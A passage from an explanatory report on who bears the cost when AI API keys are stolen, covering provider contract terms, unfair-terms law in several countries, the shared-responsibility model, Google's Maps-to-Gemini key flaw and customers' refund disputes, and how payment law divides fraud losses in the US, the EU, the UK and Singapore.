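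The chain also affects who can see the misuse. AWS promises not to disclose a customer's content to third parties except to comply with the law (1.4), and it defines that content to include whatever an End User sends and the results returned. If the thief counts as an End User, the thief's prompts are legally the victim's content, so AWS's promise covers them, and Anthropic may see none of them unless the separate terms allow it.

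This is awkward because Anthropic probably knows best what an attempt to get round its safeguards looks like, while AWS can more easily notice a sudden jump in use. Perhaps neither has enough evidence to recognise a fraud. A company that sells direct can look at both kinds of evidence. OpenAI, for instance, is allowed to use customers' prompts and outputs to prevent abuse (4.2).

If a firm's monitoring service lost the key, the firm can claim against that supplier under their contract, but suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees too. The cap on a cheap service would cover very little of an $80,000 bill.

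### When the law overrides the terms

US customers of AWS agree to Washington law, and US customers of OpenAI and Anthropic agree to California law. Courts in both states can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, roughly one that is harshly one-sided and that the weaker party had no real choice but to accept. Businesses find unconscionability hard, but not impossible, to prove. In *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a California appeal court refused to enforce a manufacturer's standard disclaimers against a farming company whose new tomato-processing equipment had failed. In *M. A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), Washington's Supreme Court enforced a software maker's liability limit against a building contractor, even though a faulty program had produced a bid almost $2 million too low.

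For most of the bill, a stolen-key case looks more like *Mortenson*. The customer can usually restrict its key and may be able to cap its spending, and making it pay discourages false theft reports. The customer has a better argument about charges incurred after it reports the theft, because the platform then knows the calls are unauthorized and is still selling access.

US law also reads a duty of good faith into contracts. The duty can't override an express term, but courts apply it when one party has discretion that affects the other, such as the right to suspend an account. A platform that knew of a theft and let the charges continue to earn the fees would be acting in bad faith. Slow support alone probably wouldn't be bad faith, so the duty may not help with an ordinary delay.

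Few of these arguments will reach a judge. All three providers require arbitration for most disputes with US customers and rule out class actions. AWS's and OpenAI's terms allow small-claims court for claims that qualify, but an $80,000 claim is far too large. Arbitrators usually decide in private, so a public body of rulings on whether a thief is a User is unlikely to develop.

In the EU, the main directive on unfair terms protects only consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or profession, so it doesn't cover the invented firm. A student who opens an account for a hobby may be protected, because protection depends on the contract's purpose, and a provider can't change that by labelling its terms as business terms. The EU's Data Act does protect businesses against some terms that a stronger company imposes, but those rules concern data, not ordinary charges for running a model.

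For AWS customers in the EU, the general indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that AWS's gross negligence or willful misconduct caused the loss, and the liability cap doesn't protect AWS in those cases either (11.15). UK customers sign with the same Luxembourg company but don't get these exceptions, which cover only accounts in the EU.

The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a business challenge unreasonable exclusions of liability in another company's standard terms, but it fits these contracts poorly. A clause that makes the customer pay a bill isn't an exclusion of liability. Also, Luxembourg law governs AWS's contracts with UK customers, and Irish law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Choosing foreign law normally takes a contract outside the Act, unless the provider did so mainly to escape it.

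Australia protects small firms best. Its ban on unfair terms in standard contracts covers businesses with fewer than 100 employees or a turnover under A$10 million. A term is void if it creates a significant imbalance, would harm the small firm, and isn't reasonably necessary to protect the other party's legitimate interests. Since November 9, 2023, courts have also been able to fine companies for using such terms. One week later, Google Cloud changed several clauses, including those on billing and payment disputes, to comply with the law.

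AWS's change for Australian small businesses is limited. The indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that AWS's gross negligence or criminal misconduct caused the loss, but AWS defines gross negligence as an act by an employee who has authority to bind the company and willfully disregards an obvious risk. A support agent who leaves a theft report unanswered for ten hours almost certainly lacks that authority. The clause on unauthorized activity is unchanged, so an Australian firm would have to ask a court or arbitrator to strike it out.

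Choosing California law in its contract may not exempt Anthropic from the Australian rules. In *Karpik v Carnival* (2023), Australia's High Court applied them to a cruise passenger's contract that was made abroad under foreign law, because the cruise company did business in Australia. If the rules apply, a provider would have to show why it needs to charge for use after a customer has reported a theft. Preventing first-party fraud is a legitimate interest, but it is a much weaker reason once the provider has had time to check the report.

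### The invented case under AWS's and Anthropic's terms

Under the wording of either agreement, the firm owes the whole $80,000. It can try to avoid paying the $20,000 that built up after its report by arguing good faith or unconscionability. AWS can respond that clause 2.5 requires a customer who learns that an End User is breaking the rules to suspend that user's access immediately. If the firm could have deleted its key at hour 30 but waited for AWS to do so, it was arguably in breach during the ten hours in which that $20,000 built up. Platforms sometimes forgive part of such bills, though these agreements don't oblige them to.

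AWS's rules on notices make the timing worse for the firm. An email from AWS counts as received when AWS sends it, even if nobody reads it, so if the alert at hour 2 is a notice under these rules, the firm received it at hour 2. A formal notice to AWS has to go by fax, courier, registered mail or personal delivery. That clause probably doesn't govern an ordinary theft report, but a careful customer would also send a formal notice. Anthropic accepts notices by email, and the customer's duty to report begins only when the customer believes there is a problem. A firm that never opened the alert hasn't broken that duty.

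This example applies the earlier illustrative split to the $400,000, with 50% of the blame on the thief, 40% on the firm and 10% on the platform. The table leaves out legal costs and assumes the thief isn't one of Anthropic's Users.

| Outcome | Under AWS's terms | Under Anthropic's terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each party owes only its own share | Firm pays its $160,000 and reimburses the platform's $40,000 | Firm pays $160,000; platform pays $40,000 |
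| Firm's total with the usage bill | $280,000 | $240,000 |
| Outsider collects the whole $400,000 from the platform | Firm must reimburse all $400,000 | Platform can seek the firm's $160,000 share, but the cap may cut this to $2,400 |
| Firm's total with the usage bill | $480,000 | $240,000, or $82,400 if the cap applies |

The last row includes the cap because Anthropic's cap covers negligence and any claim related to the agreement, which may include a platform's claim against the firm for its share of an award. Under AWS's terms, the indemnity overrides the cap, so the firm would also bear the thief's half.

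These totals assume the firm can pay. A business that spends $200 a month on AI may well not have $480,000. If it goes bankrupt, AWS will recover only a fraction and bear most of the outsider's loss itself, much as Anthropic would. The broad indemnity is worth far more against a large account holder, such as the company that lost almost $1 million to Jet Night.

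## How the shared-responsibility model decides who pays in practice

When customers ask a platform to forgive a bill for stolen usage, support staff often cite the shared-responsibility model, the cloud industry's division of security tasks, rather than a clause of the contract. Under this model, the provider secures the service, and the customer secures its own use of the service, including its keys. Google's staff gave this answer repeatedly in 2026, when thieves were running up large bills with keys that Google had once told customers they could publish.

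### A list of tasks with no line for the invoice

AWS popularised the model around 2010. AWS says it handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. If a firm rents a virtual server, AWS secures the building, the hardware and the software that divides one machine among many customers. The firm updates the operating system, sets the firewall and controls who can log in. If the firm rents storage instead, AWS runs the operating system too, and the firm manages its data and permissions.

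A firm that calls a finished AI model has even less to manage. It decides what to send, how to use the answers and who holds the key. AWS's chart for generative AI, published in 2023, has five levels, from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch, and the customer's tasks grow with each level. Microsoft's shared-responsibility model for AI divides the work into three layers: the AI platform, the application built on it and the way people use it. In Microsoft's general cloud chart, the customer is responsible for its data, devices, accounts and access, whichever service it buys.

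Every version of the shared-responsibility model makes the customer responsible for protecting the key, but the platform controls most of the ways to limit the damage if it is stolen. On a rented server, the customer can install its own alarms, but a thief with a model key sends requests straight to the platform, bypassing the customer's software. The customer therefore depends on whatever limits, alerts and usage figures the platform provides.

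Google Cloud promotes a variant it calls "shared fate", in which the provider helps customers with their share of security instead of leaving them to handle it alone. Google offers secure defaults, tested configuration templates and a route to cyber insurance. It has applied something like this to bills at least once. *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million* (Weiss, 2023) reported that Google promised to cover costs from crypto-mining attacks, in which intruders use a victim's rented computers to earn cryptocurrency. The promise applied to buyers of Google's premium security product, for mining that the product failed to detect, so it worked like a warranty on that product.

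None of these charts specifies who pays the bill. That duty comes from the contract. A customer that neglects its task gives the platform a reason to blame it, but the charts don't set the customer's share of the loss or specify who pays for usage after the customer has reported the theft. The charts also give the provider tasks, including the one Google got wrong, deciding which services a given key can access.

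### How Maps keys became Gemini keys

For more than a decade, Google used one type of key for many services. A business that wanted a Google map on its website followed Google's instructions and pasted the key into the page, where any visitor could read it. The security checklist for Firebase, Google's toolkit for building apps, stated that such keys were not secret. This advice was reasonable while the keys mainly identified which project to bill for cheap services.

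Gemini accepted the same keys. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that when someone at a company enables the Gemini API for a project, every existing unrestricted key in that project can call Gemini, including the one on the public website, and Google sends no warning. Keys were usually unrestricted because that was the default for new ones. Anyone who copied the key from the website could run up charges and read files the company had uploaded to Gemini.

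Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched a large public archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. The owners included banks, security firms and Google. One of Google's keys had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

Google changed its view within two weeks. Truffle reported the flaw on November 21, 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. On December 2, after seeing examples from its own websites, Google reclassified the report from a customer issue to a bug. By December 12 it had started blocking exposed keys from Gemini. The root cause was still unfixed when Truffle published in February 2026.

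The full repair took until summer. On May 7, Google began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been dormant. Google (2026) announced that Gemini would refuse all unrestricted keys from June 19, "to prevent unauthorized usage and billing risks". It also planned to reject all keys of the old type from September, leaving only the newer keys tied to a service account. Truffle Security accepts in *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) that this fixes the core problem.

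### The bills

The best-known bill, the three Mexican developers' $82,314, dates from February 11 and 12, 2026, before Truffle's disclosure. A Google representative told them that customers must secure their own credentials under the shared-responsibility model, according to Tech Newsday. Tom's Hardware reported that one developer wrote on Reddit that the charge would bankrupt the company. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that Google had offered no adjustment at that point. Nobody has shown how the key leaked. It may have been an ordinary stolen Gemini key, though people often cite the case as an example of the Maps flaw.

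Rod Danan's case fits the flaw much better. He runs Prentus, a company that helps people prepare for job interviews, and his Google bill had never passed $50 a month. In March he learned by email that Google had charged him $3,000. Google charged him another $5,000 while he looked for the cause, and by the time he shut the service off the total was $10,138, almost all of it for AI video and images that his company had never used. Danan had published his Maps key because Google told him to, according to Johnson (2026) in *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*, a report for the technology news site The Register.

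Google told Johnson that the problem is industry-wide and that the vast majority of such incidents start with leaked credentials, such as keys in public code. It advised customers to turn on two-factor authentication and audit their keys. Its description is probably right for stolen AI keys in general, but it doesn't apply to Danan's case, because he had put his key where Google's instructions told him to.

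Many other victims posted on Google's own forums. Their posts give only one side and were often written to put pressure on Google, though several quote support emails or include detailed logs. In *Unexpected $67k+ Gemini API spike in 19 hours* (2026), a South Korean startup writes that thieves used a key Firebase had created automatically in 2016. Google had said it would restrict such keys to Firebase services from May 2024, but the startup says its key was never restricted. Support replied that the project "may have been compromised" and refused to adjust the bill. The startup says it never used Gemini in its product, but the flaw Leon describes arises only if someone switches Gemini on for the project, and the post doesn't explain who did.

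In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), the owner of a family tyre shop in Brazil writes that he approved Gemini himself in December 2025 while building a small internal tool in AI Studio, Google's website for Gemini developers. He didn't know that this would also let the unrestricted Maps key he had made in 2021 access Gemini. On June 10, nine days before Google cut such keys off, that key was used for about 594,000 calls. AI Studio had limited its own new keys to Gemini, which he takes as proof that Google knew what a safe key looked like.

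Fixing the Maps flaw did not end the thefts. In *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026), a Polish taxi dispatch company describes more than a million requests in 90 minutes on July 10, three weeks after the cut-off. The requests came through a service account, a different kind of credential. Google's automatic systems cut the company's quota and stopped the traffic while the company's staff slept.

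### Caps that rise by themselves

Until March 2026, Gemini customers couldn't set a hard spending limit in AI Studio. OpenAI and Anthropic already offered one, according to PPC Land (2026). Google Cloud offered budgets, but these only send alerts. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes the case of Jesse Davies, an Australian consultant whose charges built up overnight.

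On March 16, Google introduced monthly spending caps that customers can set for each project. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, warn that a cap takes about ten minutes to act and that the customer pays for anything spent during the delay. With a $1,000 cap, the invented firm would pay about $1,330. At the rate in the Polish case, the ten-minute delay alone would cost about $1,550.

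Google also set a cap of its own on each account, which rises with the customer's payment history. Google's *Billing* guide gives the steps:

| Tier | How an account qualifies | Monthly cap on Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Active billing account | $250 |
| 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since first payment | $2,000 |
| 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

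The upgrade is automatic, and payments for any Google Cloud product count towards it. A shop that pays $50 a month for maps qualifies for a Gemini cap of at least $20,000 after 20 months, even if it has never used Gemini. The published criteria don't exclude payments for stolen usage, so paying for a thief's usage could apparently help to raise the cap. One customer told Johnson that a $250 cap had failed to limit spending, and Google confirmed that the cap can rise to $100,000 without the customer doing anything.

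The hypothetical firm would reach the third tier after five months of normal use. A $20,000 cap would stop the thief's spending at hour 10. A $100,000 cap would not stop it, because the whole bill is $80,000. If the firm had stayed on the first tier, the thief would have hit the cap in under eight minutes.

Raising a customer's cap automatically when it has a good payment record keeps a growing business online, but a history of paying bills doesn't show that the customer wants to spend a hundred times more this month. Google told The Register it would keep the automatic increases.

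For customers who pay after use, Google charges the card whenever the amount owed reaches a set threshold. The Brazilian owner reports charges of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 reais within 31 minutes, until the card reached its limit. Google has since moved many customers to prepayment, though the service can keep running briefly after the prepaid balance runs out. Customers can also set a monthly limit on automatic top-ups.

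### Who got money back

Google publishes no refund rate. It tells customers in Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues* that usage on a compromised account "will be billed" up to the moment its systems actually stop, and that it considers adjustments case by case. Results vary a good deal. The table uses the customers' own figures, except for Prentus and the Mexican developers, whose cases the press reported.

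| Customer | Disputed charges | Latest reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prentus | $10,138 | Google refused, then repaid it after The Register's story |
| Mexican developers | $82,314 | No adjustment by early March 2026 |
| South Korean startup | Over $67,000 | Refused; under further review on May 23 |
| Owner of a small web app | $9,337 | Refused, then a credit of $7,040 |
| Swedish health and fitness firm | Over SEK 200,000 | Credits of about SEK 191,000, but no cash by July 1 |
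| Owner of a Maps key from 2018 | About $19,500 | Full adjustment approved on August 24, not yet processed on September 10 |
| Polish taxi firm | $13,946 | Refused; the firm asked for a new review on July 30 |

Google reimbursed both people Johnson had named, Danan and Isuru Fonseka, after the story was published, so press attention clearly helped. Refunds that depend on press coverage are hard to defend as the application of any model.

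Several customers describe a ceiling of about 75% on Google's credits. Gustafsson (2026), in *Production project hijacked April 23, 200,000+ SEK fraud, 5 open support cases*, writes that Google declined to credit a quarter of her Swedish firm's loss under its "shared security guidelines". Her figures are consistent only if the total loss had grown to about SEK 255,000. The web-app owner, in *[CRITICAL-BUG] Massive Overbilling by Gemini API ($9,337.48)* (2026), reports that Google credited 75% and said its process allowed no more. An Indian founder who replied to the Brazilian owner mentions the same percentage on a bill of about $80,000. Three posts are not enough to establish a policy, and the full adjustment for the 2018 key shows that any ceiling has exceptions.

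If customers must bear the missing quarter because they were careless, Google should be able to say what they did wrong. Gustafsson's firm did make a mistake, exposing Gemini keys in its own code, though she complains that support staff never told her to replace the stolen key while the theft was going on. The web-app owner's case is less clear. He says Google warned him of suspicious activity a week before the charges and that he replaced the key within the hour. Either the thief had some other way in or the replacement didn't work, and the posts don't show which. In *Following up on closed billing bug thread*, another customer says support limited his refund to 90% for a charge caused by Google's own billing error. If so, part of the shortfall in these cases may be unrelated to security.

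Google's teams also seem to reach different conclusions about the same theft. In *API key created in 2021 billed for Gemini APIs* (2026), a customer quotes one team as finding that the key had leaked and that a thief had very probably used it. Two days later, the customer received a notice that the charges were valid. Both statements can be true, since the contract makes customers pay for unauthorized use. The Polish case is worse for Google, because the firm says one team opened a security case over a possible compromise and the billing review then found no evidence of any abuse.

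Even a successful claim can bring little relief. Google often gives credit towards future use, and the Brazilian owner estimates his shop would need about five years to spend his. Customers can ask their bank to reverse a card payment, but if the bank sides with the customer and Google doesn't, Google treats the amount as an overdue balance. The owner of the 2018 key, who had bought through a reseller, writes in *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* that Google had already collected the money from the reseller, which then wanted it from the customer.

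### AWS and Microsoft

AWS has forgiven charges from stolen keys for years without promising to. In an early case, the developer Andrew Hoffman accidentally published his AWS keys on GitHub around the end of 2014. He woke to a bill of $2,375 for servers that someone had started overnight, and Amazon dropped the charge. Keeping the keys secret was his responsibility, so Amazon was being generous, though the refund cost it little and it wanted developers to keep experimenting.

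A 2024 case is closer to the Gemini charges, because a platform rule was at fault. Maciej Pocwierz created an empty, private storage area on AWS whose name happened to match a default setting in a popular program. Copies of that program around the world tried to save files there. AWS refused the requests but billed him more than $1,300 for them in a day or so. It cancelled the bill as an exception, and within weeks it stopped charging customers for refused requests from outsiders. AWS accepted that customers shouldn't pay for strangers' requests they couldn't prevent, although the shared-responsibility model didn't require the change.

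Microsoft has passed much of the risk to resellers. Under its partner programme, a reseller owes Microsoft for fraudulent use of Azure and has to recover the money itself. The reseller may know its customers well enough to notice something odd, but it sees the traffic later and in less detail than Microsoft does. Azure's free accounts have a spending limit that stops the service, which ordinary pay-as-you-go accounts have long lacked. Microsoft can evidently build such a limit, and it uses one where it would otherwise bear the cost.

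### Capital One and Snowflake

Courts have examined the division of tasks between platform and customer mostly in lawsuits over stolen data, where outsiders sue both. In 2019 the bank Capital One disclosed that Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, had taken data on about 100 million Americans from its AWS storage. She had exploited a badly configured firewall to make one of the bank's servers return its temporary cloud login. That login gave access to far more than the server needed. Thompson also mined cryptocurrency on victims' accounts, so she caused usage charges as well as harm to outsiders.

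Amazon argued that Capital One was responsible for configuring its firewall and permissions and had misconfigured both. People whose data Thompson took sued Amazon as well as the bank, arguing that AWS had long known its servers could be tricked into releasing login credentials this way and hadn't changed the design. AWS released a more secure design in November 2019, a few months after the breach became public.

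In September 2020 Judge Anthony Trenga, in a federal court in Virginia, allowed negligence claims against both Capital One and Amazon to proceed. A judge has to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' facts are true, so he didn't find that Amazon had been careless, but the shared-responsibility model didn't get Amazon out of the case. Capital One, which a US bank regulator had already fined $80 million, settled for $190 million in a deal that also ended the claims against Amazon. The court approved the settlement in 2022, so no trial decided whether a cloud provider is liable for a known weakness in its platform's design when the customer also made a mistake.

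The Snowflake litigation is closer to a stolen-key case. Snowflake stores and analyses data for large companies, and in 2024 thieves logged in to its customers' accounts with passwords that malware had collected, in some cases years earlier. About 165 customers may have lost data. Mandiant investigated and found no break-in at Snowflake itself. The affected accounts didn't use multi-factor authentication, and many customers hadn't changed their passwords in years.

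On a strict reading of the model, customers were responsible for all of those failures. But Snowflake had left multi-factor authentication to individual users, and did not give customers' administrators a way to require it until July 2024, after the thefts. It later made multi-factor authentication standard for new accounts.

In October 2024 a judicial panel gathered the lawsuits against Snowflake and several of its customers in a federal court in Montana. The customers have paid first. AT&T agreed in 2025 to pay $177 million over two breaches, including about $28 million for the Snowflake breach, and the retailer Neiman Marcus agreed to pay $3.5 million. By late 2025 no trial had decided whether Snowflake itself was liable.

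### When a platform's defaults weaken its case

Suppose a platform has always told customers that a key is secret, lets them restrict it, and offers a spending cap that reliably stops charges. If a firm then publishes the key in its code and ignores the cap, the platform can fairly make the firm pay, at least for charges before the firm reports the theft.

Danan's case is at the other extreme. Google told him to publish the key and later expanded what it could do, so he had done his part as Google defined it. That expansion caused the loss, and it would still be Google's responsibility even if he could have found the restriction setting by searching for it, because a customer can't reasonably check old keys against services that don't exist yet.

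Defaults in between are harder to judge, and the useful test is whether the customer could have known about the setting and changed it at the time. A customer who leaves a key unrestricted despite a clear warning is partly responsible for that setting. A missing cap is the platform's choice, because the customer has no way to set one. METR was in that position with its free credits, as were the Mexican developers a month before Google introduced project caps. An automatic increase also counts against the platform, because it undoes the precaution of a customer who relies on a $250 limit.

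The Brazilian owner argues that Google's June repair proves the old design was defective. In a US court that argument would mostly fail, because the federal rules of evidence generally bar using later fixes to prove fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. Google's classification of the flaw as a bug on December 2, 2025 is better evidence, because it shows what Google knew months before his loss, while the keys still worked. Arbitrators, who would hear most of these disputes, don't have to follow the evidence rules and could consider both.

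The same facts can justify different splits for different parts of a bill. Suppose the invented firm had published a Maps key as its platform instructed. The platform would then have a weak claim to the $4,000 from before the alert. The firm's 28 hours of silence after the alert would still count against it, though less if the alert arrived late or looked like a routine billing email. If the firm had leaked a key that was always meant to be secret, it would have to argue that the cap was missing or had risen, and that argument covers only the charges a working cap would have stopped.

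## How payment law splits consumer fraud losses

Google's support staff have decided case by case who pays when a Gemini key is stolen. Banks have much less discretion over stolen cards, because legislation in the US, the EU and the UK fixes how much of the loss the customer can bear, how quickly the customer must report it, and which side has to prove what happened.

Payment law separates two kinds of fraud. In an unauthorized payment, a thief gets hold of a card, password or code and makes the payment. In authorized push payment fraud, the account's owner makes the payment because a fraudster has lied about who will receive it or why. Victims of unauthorized payments usually recover much more of their losses. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, says customers get a full refund in more than 98% of unauthorized card cases, but its members returned only 59% of the money that customers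 lost to authorized push payment fraud in 2024.

Calls made with a stolen API key are like unauthorized payments, even when the thief obtained the key by deception. The people who pasted an access token into UNC6993's fake portal gave away a secret, but they didn't request the calls that followed. Similarly, under the Council of the EU's (2026) compromise text for the new payment rules, a payment that a third party starts with fraudulently obtained credentials doesn't count as authorized (Article 49).

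### American credit cards and bank accounts

An American credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, and nothing for use after the card issuer learns of the theft. Congress set this limit in 1970, and Regulation Z implements it. The issuer can charge even the $50 only if it has provided a way to identify the user, such as a signature. The official commentary in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Special credit card provisions* applies this requirement to purchases by phone or online. Someone who types a stolen card number into a website has shown no identification, so the cardholder owes nothing.

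Under the U.S. Code, the issuer must prove that the use was authorized or that it has met every condition for charging the customer. It must also investigate before charging the customer. It can compare the disputed purchases with the customer's usual pattern and ask for a police report, but it can't reject a claim merely because the customer didn't file one.

Regulation Z also protects businesses, which is unusual for a consumer rule. A company with ten or more cards from one issuer for its employees can agree to bear more of the loss, but a firm with three employees is too small for this exception to apply.

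Debit cards and electronic transfers fall under Regulation E, where the customer's share grows with delay:

| When the customer reports | Most the customer can owe |
| --- | --- |
| Within two business days of learning that the card or code is lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorized transfer | No limit on transfers made after the 60 days and before the report |

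The U.S. Code's *Consumer liability* section also puts the burden of proof on the bank for the higher amounts. Suppose a customer learns on Monday that somebody has her card, and the thief takes $300 by the end of Wednesday and another $900 before she calls on Friday. She owes $500 only if the bank shows that a call by Wednesday would have prevented at least $450 of the later withdrawals. If the bank can't show that a call would have prevented any of them, she owes $50.

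Under the CFPB's commentary, carelessness does not increase a customer's liability, even if they wrote the PIN on the card. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that an agreement with the bank can lower the customer's share of the loss but not raise it.

The bank's own knowledge can also satisfy the deadline for notice. According to eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the bank may count as notified once it knows of circumstances that would lead to a reasonable belief that an unauthorized transfer has happened or may happen. A bank that has spotted the fraud therefore gains little by waiting for the customer to call. Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes, so other law governs business transfers.

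### The European Union

The EU's current law, a 2015 directive, normally limits the customer's share of an unauthorized payment to €50. A customer who acted fraudulently, or who deliberately or through gross negligence failed to protect the credentials, bears the whole loss up to the time they report it. The directive's preamble describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a code next to the card where others can easily see it. That mistake can make a European customer liable for the whole loss, but it doesn't increase an American customer's liability.

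The bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer must report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). *Judgment of the Court in Case C-665/23* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) concerned a man with a gold deposit account whose card somebody used for daily withdrawals over about two months. A customer who knows about such payments and delays reporting them, on purpose or through gross negligence, loses the refund even within the 13 months.

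Banks often held back the refund while they looked into whether the customer had been grossly negligent. On October 15, 2026, the EU court ruled that banks must pay first and try to recover the money afterwards, and that they bear the burden of proof, according to The Brussels Times' *EU court says banks must refund phishing victims before proving negligence* (2026). An adviser to the court had reached the same view earlier that year in a case against the Polish bank PKO BP, according to Chambers' *Refund first argue later*.

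That order will probably change. The EU is replacing the directive's fraud rules with a Payment Services Regulation, whose Article 56 lets a bank withhold the refund for up to 15 business days if it has objective reasons to suspect gross negligence and gives them in writing. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the governments, adopted the text 27 to 0 on October 29. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved it on December 1 and that the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14. The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so its main protections are unlikely to start before late 2028.

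The regulation keeps the €50 limit and the exception for gross negligence, and gives customers 18 months to report. Several of its other rules deal with problems that also come up with API keys:

- A record showing that the right credentials were used doesn't by itself prove that the customer made the payment, or was grossly negligent (Article 55).
- The customer owes nothing if the theft was undetectable before the payment (Article 60).
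- The bank must let customers set their own spending limits and can't change them unilaterally. If a customer raises a limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours, unless the customer has shortened or switched off the delay (Article 51).
- If the bank has objective reasons to suspect fraud and doesn't suspend the payment, the customer bears no loss, except for the customer's own fraud. The bank has to prove that it complied (Article 65).

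The last rule is a large change because a grossly careless customer can still recover if the bank ignored warning signs it saw. The current directive lets banks and business customers agree to drop several of its protections, including the limit on the customer's share of the loss and the rule on proof. But countries can extend the consumer rules to very small firms.

The new regulation gives much less protection to people who are tricked into paying. Article 59 requires a refund only when a fraudster posed as the consumer's own payment provider and the consumer reported the fraud to the police. It does not cover someone who sends money to a fake investment adviser.

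### The UK's refunds for people tricked into paying

Britain gives this second group more protection. Since October 7, 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required payment firms to refund people who were tricked into sending money from one UK account to another. The victim's bank refunds up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days, and then recovers half of the refund from the firm that received the money. The bank may withhold the first £100 of a claim. If a customer loses £10,000, the bank can refund £9,900 and collect £4,950 from the receiving firm.

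The receiving firm pays because it gave the fraudster an account. Before this rule, it had little reason to look closely at its own customers, since the loss fell on other firms' customers. The rule covers consumers, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees. A bank can refuse if the customer took part in the fraud, claimed more than 13 months after the last payment, or was grossly negligent, which the bank must prove. If the customer was vulnerable to the scam, the bank can't use the negligence exception or keep the £100.

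In the first three months, firms returned 86% of the money lost in cases the rule covered, about £27 million, according to the regulator. In 2023, UK Finance's members returned 62% of tricked customers' losses, mostly under a voluntary code. The comparison overstates the new rule's effect, because the 62% includes payments abroad and other cases the rule doesn't cover. But the gap is large enough that victims with a covered claim are probably better off.

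It is much harder to tell whether the rule prevents fraud. UK Finance recorded about 20% fewer cases in 2024, but the rule was in force for only the last 12 weeks of that year. In the first half of 2025, cases fell again, by 8%, while losses rose 12% to £257.5 million. This could be because banks are stopping small scams, or because criminals have moved to investment fraud, where each victim loses more. Refunds also encourage people to report scams they would once have kept quiet about, which raises the count. Britain introduced the rule everywhere on the same day, so there is no comparison group of similar banks without it.

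### Singapore's fixed order of payment

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 16, 2024, works as a liability waterfall, a rule that checks the parties' duties in a fixed order and charges the first one that failed. It covers phishing, where a fake website or message gets someone's banking credentials and the thief then uses them. The investigation goes in this order:

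1. If the bank or payment firm failed in one of its listed duties, it bears the loss.
2. If it met them all, but the telecom company failed in one of its own, the telecom company bears the loss.
3. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss, but can still take the dispute elsewhere.

The bank must send alerts in real time, take reports at any hour, give customers a way to freeze their own accounts, and block risky actions for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token. It must also watch for accounts being emptied. If more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves within 24 hours, the bank must either block the transfer until it has contacted the customer, or warn the customer and hold the payment for a day. Telecom companies must block text messages that use a registered sender's name without permission and filter out known phishing links.

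Singapore's list of duties is easier to apply than a test of gross negligence, because a log shows whether an alert went out. Its weakness is that a customer who did nothing foolish still bears the whole loss if the bank and the telecom company met every duty, and thieves can adapt faster than regulators can add duties. The framework also excludes malware and payments that victims made themselves. Victims made the transfer themselves in more than four in five of the scams reported to Singapore's police in 2024, so national scam totals are almost no use for judging whether the framework works.

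### The 2015 shift to chip cards

The American card networks used liability to push banks and shops to switch from magnetic stripes to chips. Thieves could copy a card's magnetic stripe and make a counterfeit that worked in shops. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copy is useless at a chip reader. This protection works only if the bank issues chip cards and the shop reads them, and by the early 2010s neither banks nor shops had made much progress.

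Under the card networks' own rules, the bank that issued a card usually paid for losses from counterfeit cards used in shops before October 1, 2015. From that date, the loss moved to the shop's side if the real card had a chip and the shop couldn't read it. The issuing bank still paid if the card had no chip or if both sides had upgraded. Cardholders' liability stayed limited to $50, whichever company bore the loss.

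Shops responded by installing chip readers. Visa counted about 392,000 American locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and about 3.1 million at the end of 2018. It also reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers fell by roughly three quarters in a little over two years. This is the most favourable fraud figure available, because Visa had promoted the change and measured only the shops that had upgraded.

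The Federal Reserve's estimates for all general-purpose cards show what happened elsewhere:

| Type of card fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | Down 21% |
| Remote, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | Up 34% |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | Up 6% |

Chip cards reduced counterfeit fraud in shops, but total fraud still rose. Some thieves surely moved online when counterfeiting became harder. Online shopping was also growing, and figures from two years can't separate the two causes. They also can't show how much of the fall in counterfeit fraud came from the liability rule, since many banks and large shops had already started to upgrade.

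The shift also cost some shops money even though they had tried to comply. Merchants sued the card networks, saying they had bought chip readers but had to wait for certification before they could use them. In the meantime, they kept paying for counterfeit-card fraud. The networks eventually settled.

### Whether protected customers grow careless

The usual objection to all these rules is moral hazard, meaning that people who know they'll get their money back stop looking after their cards and passwords. The evidence on this is thin, and some of it suggests that banks, rather than customers, grow careless when someone else pays.

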